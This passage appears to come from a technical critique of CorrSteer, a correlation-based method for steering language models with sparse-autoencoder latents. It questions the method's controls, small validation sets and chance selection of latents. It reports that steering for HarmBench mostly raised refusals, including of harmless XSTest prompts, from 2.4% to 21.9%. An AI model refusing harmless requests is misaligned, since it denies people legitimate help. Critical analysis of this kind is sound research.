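The steering results with shuffled labels are also hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy fell to 6.24% with shuffled labels and 6.29% with randomly chosen latents, and they take this as confirmation that their selection finds real task structure. But guessing among four options would give 25%, and the model scores 52% without steering. At 6%, it had mostly stopped giving valid answers, so the controls show that steering can break the model, but not what steering as gentle as CorrSteer's would do with unrelated latents.

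CorrSteer gives a latent that rarely fires a steering strength close to zero, so steering with it should leave accuracy near 52%. The collapse in accuracy therefore suggests that the controls used latents with large activations, or used strengths taken from other latents. A more informative control would shuffle the labels, run the complete selection, and scale each steering vector to the original's length. It would need many repetitions to show how much the accuracy varies.

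### Pruning and steering on new questions

Pruning tests each selected latent on questions not used to select it, which can remove latents that are useless or harmful for steering. On LLaMA, CorrSteer-P kept 24 of 31 latents for MMLU and only five for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. However, the validation set is small, at 3% of each benchmark. For HarmBench it is 12 prompts, so a single changed response moves the measured refusal rate by about eight percentage points. On Gemma, CorrSteer-P's refusal rate averaged 66% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

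The strongest evidence for CorrSteer comes from the 70% of questions set aside for testing. Cho and colleagues report these averages for Gemma:

| Benchmark | No steering | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| HarmBench | 46.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| SimpleQA | 3.78% | 3.74% | 3.80% |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 40.3% | 53.1% |

The MMLU gain of 3.3 points is several times its standard deviation of 0.6 across seeds. This gain is evidence that the combined steering vectors changed the model's behaviour, because the researchers steered the model and measured its new answers. The HarmBench gain is also large, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly reflects a greater tendency to refuse. In a separate test at the default steering strength, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2.4% to 21.9%.

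All 25 published correlations for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exceed the noise threshold, but every version of CorrSteer lowered accuracy on it. Answer length may be one reason for the correlations. A latent's maximum activation tends to be higher over a longer answer, so it can correlate with correctness simply because right and wrong answers differ in length.

Even where steering succeeds, the correlations may not have selected the right latents. Cho and colleagues found that CorrSteer already works on MMLU with about 100 selection questions. With so few questions, the largest correlation in a layer would typically reach 0.38 from noise alone. That is higher than the published full-sample correlation for 22 of the 25 layers. Many of the latents selected from 100 questions must therefore have been selected by chance. Either a few well-chosen latents produce most of the gain,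 or many different latents would have a similar effect.

Another CorrSteer experiment favours the second possibility. Steering with one latent raised MMLU accuracy to only 53.0%. Also adding the autoencoder's decoder bias, a constant vector that does not depend on the correlations, raised accuracy to 55.4% in a single comparison, against 56.3% for the full method. CorrSteer suggests that this vector makes the model follow the answer format more closely.

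In a later test, Cho and colleagues removed the 11 latents whose labels describe formatting or structure and steered with the other 14. This kept 89% of the MMLU gain, so they conclude that the improvement comes from knowledge. That conclusion depends on automatically generated labels, and a latent labelled as medical terminology could still affect the answer format. Steering with randomly chosen latents at the same strength would be a better comparison.

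We can't determine from the SimpleQA steering results whether the correlations were coincidences. Cho and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the method being unable to add facts that the model doesn't know. This is plausible, but latents selected by chance would also produce no improvement. A direct check would be to count how many of the 3,028 test questions each of LLaMA's nine tied latents fires on, and how many of those the unsteered model answers correctly. At the same firing rate, each latent would fire two or three times. If the ties are coincidences, almost all of those firings should be on questions the model gets wrong.
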